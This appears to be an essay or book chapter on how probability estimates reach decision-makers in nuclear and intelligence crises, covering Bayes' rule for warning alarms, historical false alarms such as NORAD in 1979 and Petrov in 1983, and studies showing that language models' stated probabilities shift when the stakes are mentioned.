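Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a spread of probabilities always implies a single figure for the purpose of choosing what to do. They ask the reader to imagine two urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. Someone who cannot tell them apart, and wins a prize for drawing red, has this chance:

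½ × 40% + ½ × 80% = 60%.

Acting as though the chance were lower gives the pessimist extra weight. On this view, advisers should give one figure and say how far new intelligence might move it, because a president needs to know this when deciding whether to wait.

Averaging the two estimates is sound if both deserve equal weight, but Obama could not tell whether they did, because he was given the numbers without the reasons for the gap. Analysts at 40% and 80% might have disagreed about a photograph, or one might have been more cautious after the error over Iraq's weapons. Averaging would also not remove a mistake the analysts shared, which was possible because they were all working from much the same evidence.

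When the chances are tiny, one high estimate can largely determine the average. If one analyst puts the chance of a nuclear attack at 0.1% and another at 4%, the urn method averages them to 2.05%, almost all of which comes from the second analyst's estimate. That figure may be right, but a head of government who sees only "2%" cannot know that it rests mostly on one person's view.

### Low probabilities that became zero

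Israel has twice suffered from the opposite error. In the autumn of 1973 Egypt and Syria massed troops on its borders. Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this assumption "the concept". On 5 October the analysts listed many signs that Egypt was preparing an offensive, but still saw a low probability that it intended to resume fighting.

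The chief of staff put the regular forces on high alert that day. But most of Israel's army were reservists, and the government began calling them up in large numbers only the next morning, after a source of Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, warned that war was hours away. Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon, and more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, blamed military intelligence for clinging to the concept.

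"Low" had the same vagueness as "serious possibility", but the larger fault was that the judgement depended on a premise about Egypt's thinking. Some invented figures show why that matters. Suppose the analysts were 90% sure of the concept, and that the chance of war was 1% if it was right and 60% if it was wrong:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%.

Nearly all of the danger comes from the possibility that the premise is false, so an assessment that reports only the 1% leaves out most of the risk, even if it lists many troop movements. Experience had also made the premise look safer than it was. In the spring of 1973, Israeli military intelligence thought war unlikely, Israel prepared for one anyway at considerable expense, and no war came.

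On October 7, 2023, almost exactly fifty years after the Yom Kippur War began, Hamas and other armed groups from Gaza attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. The New York Times reported that November that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's plan for such an assault more than a year earlier and had considered it beyond the group's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel answered that the scenario was imaginary. The night before the attack, Israeli services noticed unusual activity in Gaza, including the activation of Israeli SIM cards. Senior officers discussed it by telephone but did not order a general alert.

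Ministers in 1973 were at least told that the probability of war was low, whereas in 2023 officials judged that Hamas was unable to carry out the plan, so nobody had to estimate the chance of an attack. It is unclear whether the plan ever reached Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Even a 2% chance of an assault on that scale would have justified posting more soldiers at the border fence on a holiday weekend, a precaution that would have threatened nobody.

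### The faults, and a warning about the sample

| Case | What readers received | What went wrong in the presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia, 1951 | "Serious possibility" | No number, so the authors' own disagreement stayed hidden |
| Bay of Pigs, 1961 | "Fair chance" | No number, and the phrase outlived its conditions and the original plan |
| Al-Qaeda, 2001 | "Probably do not", with no assurance | No estimate of the remaining chance, and a response cut loose from the analysis |
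| VRYAN, early 1980s | 45 on a scale of relative power | A measure of strength stood in for the chance of attack |
| Bin Laden, 2011 | Figures from 30% to 95% | No explanation of why the figures differed |
| Israel, 1973 | "Low probability" | The judgement hid its dependence on one premise |
| Israel, 2023 | A plan judged beyond Hamas's ability | Nobody stated the chance that this judgement was wrong |

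These cases are famous mostly because something went wrong, or because the target was bin Laden. Historians seldom write about crises in which an analyst reported a small chance, a minister understood it and nothing happened. We therefore cannot tell from these cases how often leaders misread estimates, or which fault is most common. The United States is also overrepresented, because it has declassified more of its records than most countries.

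Hindsight makes some estimates look worse than they were. Fischhoff points out that a single outcome can refute a probability only if the forecaster said 0% or 100%. Bin Laden's presence in the compound did not prove the 95% estimate right or the 30% estimate wrong. Deciding what counts as an error can also be hard. A CIA essay, *On the Accuracy*, raises the question of how far above 500 the true number must be before anyone should call a forecast of 500 wrong.

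Suppose an intelligence service assesses twenty separate crises and calls the chance of war "low" each time, meaning 5%. Even if every estimate is correct, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of the crises ends in war. A commission of inquiry would then examine that crisis, but it would also need the records of the other nineteen to judge the service fairly.

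## Work out the probability from base rates and false alarms

An intelligence service can keep a fair record of its estimates, including those made in crises that passed without an attack, only if each estimate makes clear what would count as the event. "State B may attack in the coming days" is too vague because it doesn't define an attack or set a deadline. If State B fired a few artillery shells over the border a week later, one official could call the warning correct and another could call it a false alarm.

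### State what would count

In the invented crisis, State A's tool should attach its probability to a statement such as "State B will launch at least one nuclear-armed missile at the territory or armed forces of State A between 02:00 on 4 June and 02:00 on 7 June, Greenwich time."

Each part of the statement helps prevent disputes about what counts. A test launch into the ocean doesn't count. A missile that fails in flight does, because the statement concerns the launch, not the explosion. An attack on an ally of State A needs a separate estimate. The statement gives clock times because "the next 72 hours" would refer to a different period each time an official forwarded the report.

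The probability of the same danger also depends on the time window. Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* gives the example of a nuclear war with a 0.1% chance of occurring each year, which amounts to about 1% over ten years and roughly 10% over a hundred.

### Combine the base rate with the evidence

Staff now need the base rate and a measure of how far the new evidence should move it. Bayes' rule combines the two. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 1 in 10,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 9,999.

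odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The base rate gives the odds before the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence appears when the threat is real than when there is no threat.

Suppose that State B attacks in 1 of every 10,000 crisis windows of 72 hours. Mobile launchers leave their garrisons in 90% of the windows in which it is preparing an attack, and in 2% of all other windows because of exercises or State B's own fears. Then:

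likelihood ratio = 90% ÷ 2% = 45

odds after the evidence = (1 to 9,999) × 45 = 45 to 9,999

probability = 45 ÷ (45 + 9,999) ≈ 0.45%

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of a million such windows, 100 end in attack, and the launchers move in 90 of those. They also move in 19,998 of the 999,900 windows without an attack. State A therefore gets 20,088 alarms, and 90 of them, or about 1 in 220, are real.

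The alarm raises the estimated probability of an attack 45-fold, but the probability that no attack will come is still more than 99.5%. Readers may panic if they see only the first figure, or dismiss the alarm if they see only the second.

### Why "90% detection" misleads

A display reading "90% detection" gives the share of attacks that set off the alarm. The commander needs the share of alarms that are set off by attacks, which here is 0.45%. Someone who mistakes the first figure for the second overstates the probability of an attack by a factor of 200.

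The detection rate also has little effect on the probability that an alarm signals a real attack. Catching every attack would raise that probability only from 0.45% to 0.5%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to about 4.3%. Vendors will prefer to advertise the detection rate, so buyers should ask how often the alarm goes off when there is no attack.

Cold War records give an idea of realistic false-alarm rates. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report for the US Senate, counted the conference calls that officers held to assess warnings at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attack. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 calls about detections that might have threatened North America, roughly one every four days. At that rate, more than half of all 72-hour windows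 would contain such a call, so a call alone could not double the odds of an attack.

Four warnings, all false, advanced to a second type of conference, which brings in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Four in eighteen months is a false alarm in about 2% of 72-hour windows, the same rate as the invented tool's. The third type, which would bring in the president, had never taken place. NORAD had kept no records of false messages produced by its own equipment before June 1980, and its spokesmen guessed that there were two or three a year. Without such records, staff have to guess the false alarm rate, which affects the result more than any other number in the calculation.

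### When a second system agrees

The table below shows the probability of attack for three base rates, with the likelihood ratio kept at 45. The last two columns add a second system of the same quality that also raises an alarm.

| Base rate per 72-hour window | One alarm | Two independent alarms | Two alarms from the same feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.3% | 67% | 4.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.45% | 17% | 0.45% |
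| 1 in 100,000 | 0.045% | 2.0% | 0.045% |

If the second system is independent, staff can multiply the odds by 45 again, and the probability in the middle row rises to 17%. If it processes the same satellite feed in the same way, it raises the alarm whenever the first one does, whether or not an attack is coming. Its alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 0.45%.

Many real pairs of systems fall between these two cases. Suppose that after the first system raises an alarm, the second also raises one 95% of the time if the attack is real and 50% of the time if there is no attack. The second alarm then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9 and raises the probability to about 0.85%.

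Alarms from separate hardware are not necessarily independent. A satellite that photographs the launchers and an antenna that intercepts their radio traffic share no parts, but a large military exercise would set off both even if both were working correctly. Staff should therefore ask what innocent event could explain both alarms, as well as whether the two systems share any equipment.

The same caution applies to AI models. Suppose State A gives one intelligence summary to three language models and all three flag an attack. If their errors are independent and each model has a likelihood ratio of 45, the probability of an attack is 90%. It could be as low as 0.45% if the models learned from similar data and make the same mistakes. Staff cannot tell which figure is closer from the number of models that agree. They would have to run the models on many past periods without an attack and record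 how often a second model raises a false alarm when the first one has.

An attack warning is less likely to be real if an independent system detects nothing. If a second system that catches 90% of attacks detected nothing, the chance of an attack would fall from 0.45% to about 0.05%. In three of the four best-known missile false alarms, people doubted the warning partly because an independent system had detected nothing.

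### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a Soviet attack entered NORAD's live warning computers, according to the congressional auditors' report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981). Documents published by the National Security Archive record that screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the display looked like an all-out attack, and that a local glitch seemed unlikely because more than one command post saw it. But those command posts were all showing information from NORAD's computers, so their agreement added no evidence that the attack was real.

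Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. The test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD needed eight minutes after the data first appeared to be confident that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Newspapers blamed someone who had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander told the Air Force's chief of staff that tests could not reproduce the exact failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980).

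The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoir of Robert Gates, a former White House aide. A military assistant wakes Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, with a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles, and a second call raises the number to 2,200. Brzezinski is about to telephone Carter when he learns in a third call that other warning systems have detected no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places this on the night of the 1979 alarm, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, so the details are second-hand.

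The fault in June 1980 was simpler, a single bad computer chip. NORAD constantly sent other command posts a filler message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June the chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to start their engines.

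Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the satellites and radars had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different things. The command posts could check the first of these because the satellites and one type of radar also sent their data to each post without going through NORAD's computers.

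NORAD then changed the filler message so that it no longer looked like an attack, which worked better than an earlier quick software fix. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the defense secretary to Carter, reported that a program installed after 3 June to recognise the error did not immediately identify it when it recurred three days later. Despite further repairs, GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events were still occurring.

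In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, judged it a false alarm. According to Physics Today, he later said that the United States would have started a war with a barrage, not five missiles. RFE/RL adds that he distrusted the system and that ground radars were not confirming the launches. The satellite was wrong, apparently because it registered sunlight reflected by clouds as rocket exhaust.

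Some of Petrov's reasons were stronger than others. Ground radars pick up a long-range missile several minutes after a satellite detects its exhaust, so the lack of a radar detection was weak evidence at first and grew stronger with each minute. His main reason was his belief that the United States would not begin an attack with only five missiles. That was sensible, but Israeli analysts had also thought their own belief was sensible in 1973, and a country with few missiles might well begin with five.

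The alarm of 25 January 1995 involved a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched from northern Norway to study the northern lights. To Russian radar operators, it resembled a missile from a US submarine. President Boris Yeltsin reportedly opened the briefcase that would let him authorise a nuclear response. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Doubts about an attack grew as the rocket headed away from Russia and no missiles followed.

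A tool that only summarised the main warning feed would have repeated each of these false alarms. To help its reader doubt them, it would have needed to show which sensors each warning came from, which other sensors should have detected an attack by then, and whether they had. But doubt is also dangerous. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers of 1980 could have handled a real attack that happened to begin amid faulty data.

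### Missed attacks against false alarms

Nuclear planners had been trying to quantify this kind of error since the 1950s, beginning with weapons accidents. A 1957 report from Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, treated accidental detonations as acceptable if they would kill about as many Americans in an average year as natural disasters did. In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, Hellman uses the report's terms but declines to endorse that assumption. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958), written for RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, looked for ways to prevent such accidents. It proposed locks on the weapons and more sensors to keep a warhead from firing without authorisation.

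As with alarms, the value of such safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. If a lock and a sensor each fail once in 1,000 times for unrelated reasons, they fail together once in a million times. If a single fire can destroy both, most of that protection is lost.

By the 1980s, attention had shifted from the weapons to the warning systems. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, modelled the American chain of sensors, communication links and computers under four policies: launch on impact, launch on attack assessment, launch under attack, and launch on warning. For each policy, they calculated the probability of an accidental nuclear strike and the probability that the United States would be unable to respond to a real attack, because the system had malfunctioned or the attack had destroyed the forces. Waiting for impact confirms that the attack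 is real but may leave less to respond with, while launching on warning protects the missiles but relies on sensors alone.

Designers of a warning tool face the same trade-off when they decide how much evidence should trigger an alarm. Suppose State A's engineers make the invented tool stricter, so that it gives a false alarm in only 0.1% of quiet windows but catches only half of all attacks. The likelihood ratio rises to 500, and the chance of attack after an alarm rises from 0.45% to 4.8%. No setting eliminates both false alarms and missed attacks, and deciding how many of each to accept is a political judgement, like setting an action threshold.

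Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, examined how a leader's expectations affect this choice. In *The logic of accidental nuclear war*, Blair (1993) argued that both superpowers had come to depend on launch on warning and on warning systems of questionable reliability, and that the danger in a crisis was greater than most people had recognised. Bayes' rule shows that false alarms are far more persuasive in a crisis, even though the equipment performs no worse. A leader who already puts the chance of attack at 1% should raise it to about 31% after the invented tool's alarm, and to 95% after a second independent alarm. In calm times the same two alarms would leave the chance at 17% or less.

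Iklé attacked launch on warning in the Washington Post, while the physicist Richard Garwin thought it could strengthen deterrence, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The economist Thomas Schelling had already argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) for forces that could survive an attack, because a government that does not fear losing its weapons can wait out a false alarm.

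### Does nuclear war have a base rate?

All of these calculations need a base rate, and critics fairly object that nobody has one. The only nuclear attacks were in August 1945, against a country that had no nuclear weapons. No government could have measured the "1 in 10,000" in the invented case, even though it looks like a measured frequency.

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) accepts much of the objection. Congress ordered the study after Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, campaigned for scientific bodies to estimate the risk that deterrence will fail. The study found a "fundamental lack of direct evidence" about nuclear war and great uncertainty about the overall risk. Expert judgement, with all its biases, is often the only information available. The second-phase report of the same title (2024) adds that a reliable analysis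 must in principle include every route to the outcome. An analyst who overlooks one will usually underestimate the risk.

According to the National Academies, analysts can more easily estimate the answers to some narrower questions, such as whether a command network will work or how often a detector will miss, because engineers can test those parts. They can then combine the estimates in an event tree, a diagram that starts from an event such as a missile alarm and assigns a probability to each event that could follow. A related diagram, the fault tree, works backwards from the disaster. RAND has used this method to trace three routes to an unintended nuclear conflict, one of which is a false alarm.

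The study also suggests that comparing the risks of different options may be more useful to a decision-maker than knowing the absolute risk, although such comparisons generally start from an absolute figure. According to the study, AI could be useful in surveillance, warning and communications, but is probably unsuited to decisions in a nuclear crisis because so few data exist. AI models have improved enormously since 2023, but data on nuclear wars are still just as scarce.

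*What Are the Odds* (2013) argues that classical statistics are inadequate when data are this scarce, and that Bayesian methods suit the problem because they can combine limited data with other evidence. Even the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 is informative. If the annual chance had been 5%, the chance of going 81 years without an attack would have been below 2%. But 81 years without one would be unsurprising at an annual chance of either 0.1% or 0.01%, so the record is strong evidence against high rates but gives little help in choosing between low ones.

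The National Academies describe how Hellman narrows the range by elimination. A chance of 1% per day is clearly too high, since hardly anyone would expect to survive the year, and one in a million per year seems to him clearly too low. He moves both limits inward by factors of ten until he can't easily rule out what remains, and arrives at about 1% per year. The National Academies thought the approach worth investigating but noted that nobody had tested it widely.

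Hellman's figure of 1% a year can serve as a rough check on the invented base rate. Spread evenly over the year, it comes to about 1 in 12,000 for each 72-hour window. If all the danger fell in crises that took up a tenth of the year, it would be about 1 in 1,200 for each crisis window. So even if Hellman's 1% is right, the result varies by a factor of ten depending on which windows are used for comparison. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* describes probabilities based on so little evidence as "fuzzy" and treats the uncertainty about them as a separate problem.

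State A's staff can deal with much of this by reporting the probability of attack for several base rates. As the base rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the chance of attack given the launcher alarm falls from 4.3% to 0.045%. If the head of government would call State B's leader at either end of that range, nobody needs to settle the base rate first. A strike on the launchers based on this alarm would be harder to justify, since even at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, more than 95 of every 100 such alarms would be false.

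## Get the estimate from an AI model without letting the stakes distort it

State A's staff could ask a language model for the probability of an attack, or for the base rate and false-alarm rate used to calculate it. Either way, the answer should depend only on the evidence. Telling the model that a missed attack would kill millions of people gives it no evidence about State B's plans, so its answer should not change. In tests on small models, however, such statements changed the answer a great deal.

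### When only the stakes change

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) ran those tests at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft for *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They took 200 cases from 20 public datasets on civilian subjects such as finance, medicine, education and equipment failure, and wrote a short description of each. One describes a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses. The researchers gave the model only this description and asked for the probability that the student would drop out. For each case, they asked five times and averaged the answers.

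They then open a fresh context, a new conversation that contains nothing from the first. The model sees the same description, but now it must also decide whether to offer the student academic support or hold off. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to help a student who then drops out. The model gives a probability again and chooses an action. Only the stakes have changed, not the evidence about the student, so any change in the model's stated probability beyond random variation is called belief distortion.

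The researchers also checked whether the action fitted the probability given beside it. With these costs, support is the better choice whenever the chance of dropping out is above

100 ÷ (100 + 1,000) ≈ 9.1%.

A model that answers "30%" and holds off has contradicted its own figure, whether or not 30% is right.

Every case appeared with five pairs of costs, ranging from ten to one against acting to ten to one in favour. Each pair appeared in eight framings, which described the same choice as an insurance purchase, a bet, a trade and so on. With two repetitions, there were 16,000 questions for each style of prompt. The six models came from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families, and the largest had 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Language models give slightly different answers each time, so the researchers measured this random variation and allowed for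 it.

When the models answered directly, adding the costs moved their probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. Having the models write out their reasoning first did not reliably help, since the shift then ranged from 10 to 27 points. Between a quarter and a half of the decisions the models made when answering directly contradicted the probability in the same answer. These figures measure the size of the shift but not its direction, so they do not show whether high stakes raise or lower a model's estimates.

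Training each model on its own earlier probability and the action that followed from it reduced both faults. The shift in direct answers fell to between 2 and 12 points. Contradictions became less common in every model, but they still affected 16% to 43% of direct decisions when the costs were framed in a way the training had not covered. Belief distortion was two to three times as large on subjects missing from the training as on familiar ones, which is discouraging for nuclear warning because real attacks can't provide training cases. The training also taught only consistency, so a model that began with a bad estimate learned to stick to it.

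In another test, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as a remark that the support takes about 45 minutes. The correct response is to give the probability, name what is missing and make no decision. Untrained models answering directly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, the figure ranged from 85% for the weakest model to 99.7% for the best. Most models did best when two trained versions were used together, one to check that the costs were complete and the other to decide. A military tool needs the same check, because if nobody has specified how bad a mistaken strike would be, any recommendation it makes contains a value judgement that no official approved.

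### Larger models

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, tested larger models on medical decisions: GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The researchers asked each model for the probability of an illness in one conversation and for a diagnosis in another. If the probability had captured everything relevant that the model drew from the evidence, also knowing the diagnosis would not have helped predict who was really ill. In a statistical test, it did help for every model on every task. The gain was small for the stronger models. Adding the diagnosis cut the prediction error by about 5% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, compared with 15% for Llama.

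Yamin and colleagues also told the models how their probability estimates would be scored. The answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek changed about as much as they did between identical runs, while Llama's changed much more. This is mildly reassuring about the stronger models, but the prospect of a destroyed city could distort an estimate much more than a scoring rule could.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on judging which patients need emergency care. The models were very good at ranking patients by urgency, but most were poorly calibrated, which means that events they assigned a 10% probability happened more or less often than that. A model can rank every case correctly and still give probabilities that are all far too high.

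When the prompt gave no priorities, all the models behaved as though a missed emergency were worse than an unnecessary hospital visit, but how much worse depended on the model and even on its reasoning setting. An official who asks only "What should we do?" therefore gets an answer based on a trade-off they didn't choose, and that trade-off may change with the next software update.

Telling a model how to weigh different errors helps. An earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only 48% of true emergencies. In their triage study, Yamin and colleagues told the model reportedly behind that service to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit. It then caught roughly 50% more emergencies, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. However, some models adjusted less than instructed. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment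 and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 and the other models struggled to describe the trade-off they were making and to adopt a new one. It is safer to take only the probability from the model and compare it with a threshold set outside the model, an alternative the triage study offers.

None of this measures how much the prospect of a catastrophe would change a frontier model's estimate of a very small probability. A defence ministry would have to test that on the model it plans to use, with cases from its own work.

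### One question for the probability, another for the response

The experiments suggest a simple procedure:

1. Give the model the exact event, the time window and the evidence, and ask only for a probability. Leave out the possible responses, the casualty estimates and what the user already thinks.
2. Ask again in several fresh contexts and report all the answers.
3. Ask once more with the stakes included. If the answers move by more than they did between identical runs, warn the reader that this model's figure depends on how much the prompt reveals.
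4. Weigh the consequences in a separate step, using costs that officials have set, and do not feed the result back into the first question.

The second step matters more for small chances than for large ones. As with the analysts' estimates, one high answer can pull the average up sharply. If five runs on the launcher movement give 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.2%, 0.4% and 4%, the average is about 1%, while the median is 0.2%, which gives no sign of the high run. The reader should see the range, and an analyst should read the reasoning behind the 4% in case it includes something relevant that is absent from the other runs. Close agreement between runs would show that the model is consistent, but not that its estimate is accurate.

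The first step is harder for a nuclear attack than for a student dropping out, because asking about a nuclear launch reveals that the stakes are enormous. Staff can partly avoid the problem by asking narrower questions, such as how often State B's launchers have left their garrisons for exercises, and combining the answers themselves with Bayes' rule. These questions sound routine, and analysts can check many of the answers against records.

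Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, found that models forecast less accurately when asked to write a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the event than when asked directly for a forecast. Those models are now old, but the result is a reason to keep war-game storytelling out of a request for a probability. Numbers in the evidence should also stay as numbers, because Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, found that models' choices shift when phrases such as "highly unlikely" replace them.

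Giving a model more news can make its forecasts worse. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked models whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. One model correctly answered no, but switched to yes when given recent headlines that called such a rise likely. Across the whole test, news improved forecasts on finance and sport but worsened those on entertainment and technology. Because a crisis produces many rumours, staff could run the question with only confirmed reports, then add the unconfirmed ones and see how much the answer changes.

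### How well models forecast world events

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. ForecastBench, an ongoing test, compares these systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with one from the company Cassi AI in the lead.

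The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024. The institute covers the period since then with a statistical extrapolation, which it admits grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison for this reason. The criticism is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it owns the trademark "Superforecaster".

A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem because people and AI systems answer the same current questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. In the 2026 contest, four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. A team of all 274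 bots did much worse than the team of the top ten, so adding models to a panel can make its forecast worse.

Some of the apparent skill may come from market prices. ForecastBench takes many questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and shows entrants the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by 11 August no entrant had clearly beaten that price, and that 442 had done worse than they would have by copying it. State A's staff would have no market price for a secret launcher movement.

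A vendor may offer a test on past events instead. *AI forecasting in 2026* advises caution about such tests, because information about the outcome can leak into the material the model reads.

### Below 5%

These scores reveal almost nothing about very small probabilities. A common measure of forecasts, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.1% and a model always answers 4%. Its answer is forty times too high, yet the expected penalty is only

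(0.04 − 0.001)² ≈ 0.0015.

In Lu's test of 464 questions, the statistical uncertainty in the best model's score was about 0.01, more than six times the penalty for answering 4% when the true chance is 0.1%. A model could therefore be wrong by a factor of forty on every rare event and still score about as well as one that was right. The penalty is the same for answering 0.1% when the true chance is 4%, which is the more dangerous mistake in a nuclear crisis.

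Evidence also suggests that more capable models can be worse at estimating extremes. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models to forecast ranges for quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly turn, such as infections in an epidemic or house prices in a bubble. At long horizons, more capable models gave worse ranges because they set the top end too high. This happened in a simulated strategy game and with real data on COVID-19, measles, US house prices and hyperinflation. It did not happen when growth was steady, even if a crash followed. Yes-or-no scoring hid the problem, and in the strategy game it made the more capable models look better.

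In one response forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation but still followed the trend. Its middle estimates were about seven million times too high. Naming the subject of the data removed this error for COVID-19 but did not help with hyperinflation.

Mobilisation in a military crisis can follow the same pattern, accelerating for days and then stopping when leaders reach a deal. A model that extends the trend would overstate the danger. This is an inference from epidemics and prices. Merrill and colleagues asked for nothing more extreme than the top and bottom tenth of outcomes, so their results do not measure calibration below 5% either. Readers should know that a model's figure for a chance that small is a judgement without a track record.

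### The same question, asked as odds

Estimates of very small chances also depend heavily on how the question is asked, at least when people are answering. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament for experts and superforecasters, also surveyed the public about the chance of human extinction. The median answer was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage. When they were asked for odds, as in "1 in 1,000", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

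The odds version also showed people examples of very unlikely events, so the survey can't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the format. Both are plausible causes. The format could matter because people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, as in election forecasts, and see long odds in lotteries.

Professionals may be less easily swayed by the format. In the discussion beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought the format had probably affected tournament participants less, because experts mostly came with considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that an effect of six orders of magnitude could be much smaller for experts and still be large. If the format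 moved their answers by only three orders of magnitude, those answers would still change a thousandfold.

Disagreements about small chances are easier to see as ratios than as differences in percentage points. Even without a change of format, the tournament's two groups disagreed more than it seemed. On human extinction through nuclear war, the median expert answered 0.55% and the median superforecaster 0.074%. These answers are less than half a percentage point apart, but the expert figure is more than seven times the superforecaster figure.

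The survey tested people, so it does not show that language models react the same way. Staff can check this in a few minutes by asking the model for a percentage in one set of fresh runs and for odds in another, with no examples in either set, and comparing the results. If the model gives 1% in one form and 1 in 50,000 in the other, staff should not give a minister either number as the estimate.

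### Allow for the chance that the model is wrong

Suppose that every check goes well and the model reports a chance of one in a million. That figure is correct only if the reasoning and data behind it are sound, and few analyses of world politics deserve that much trust. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper on risks with low probabilities and high stakes. They split the risk into two parts:

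overall risk = (chance the analysis is sound × risk it reports) + (chance it is unsound × risk if it is unsound)

Take a reported risk of 1 in a million, a 5% chance that the model is unsound, and a risk of 1 in 1,000 if it is:

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000051, or 51 in a million.

The answer is about fifty times the reported figure, and about 98% of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Lowering the model's own estimate from one in a million to one in a billion would therefore hardly change the total, but looking for errors in the model could change it a great deal. Similarly, most of the danger in the Israeli assessment of 1973 lay in the chance that "the concept" was false.

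Careful experts make such errors. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million. Most of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-7, which they had assumed would contribute almost nothing. But the bomb's neutrons turned some of it into tritium, which fed the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Any uncertainty range the designers calculated around 6 million tons would have rested on the same false assumption about lithium.

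Twelve years earlier, physicists planning the first atomic bomb had asked whether it might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and destroy life on Earth. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had decided to go ahead only if the chance was below about three in a million, and that the calculations had put it slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, said that ignition had never been possible. The origin of the number remains unclear.

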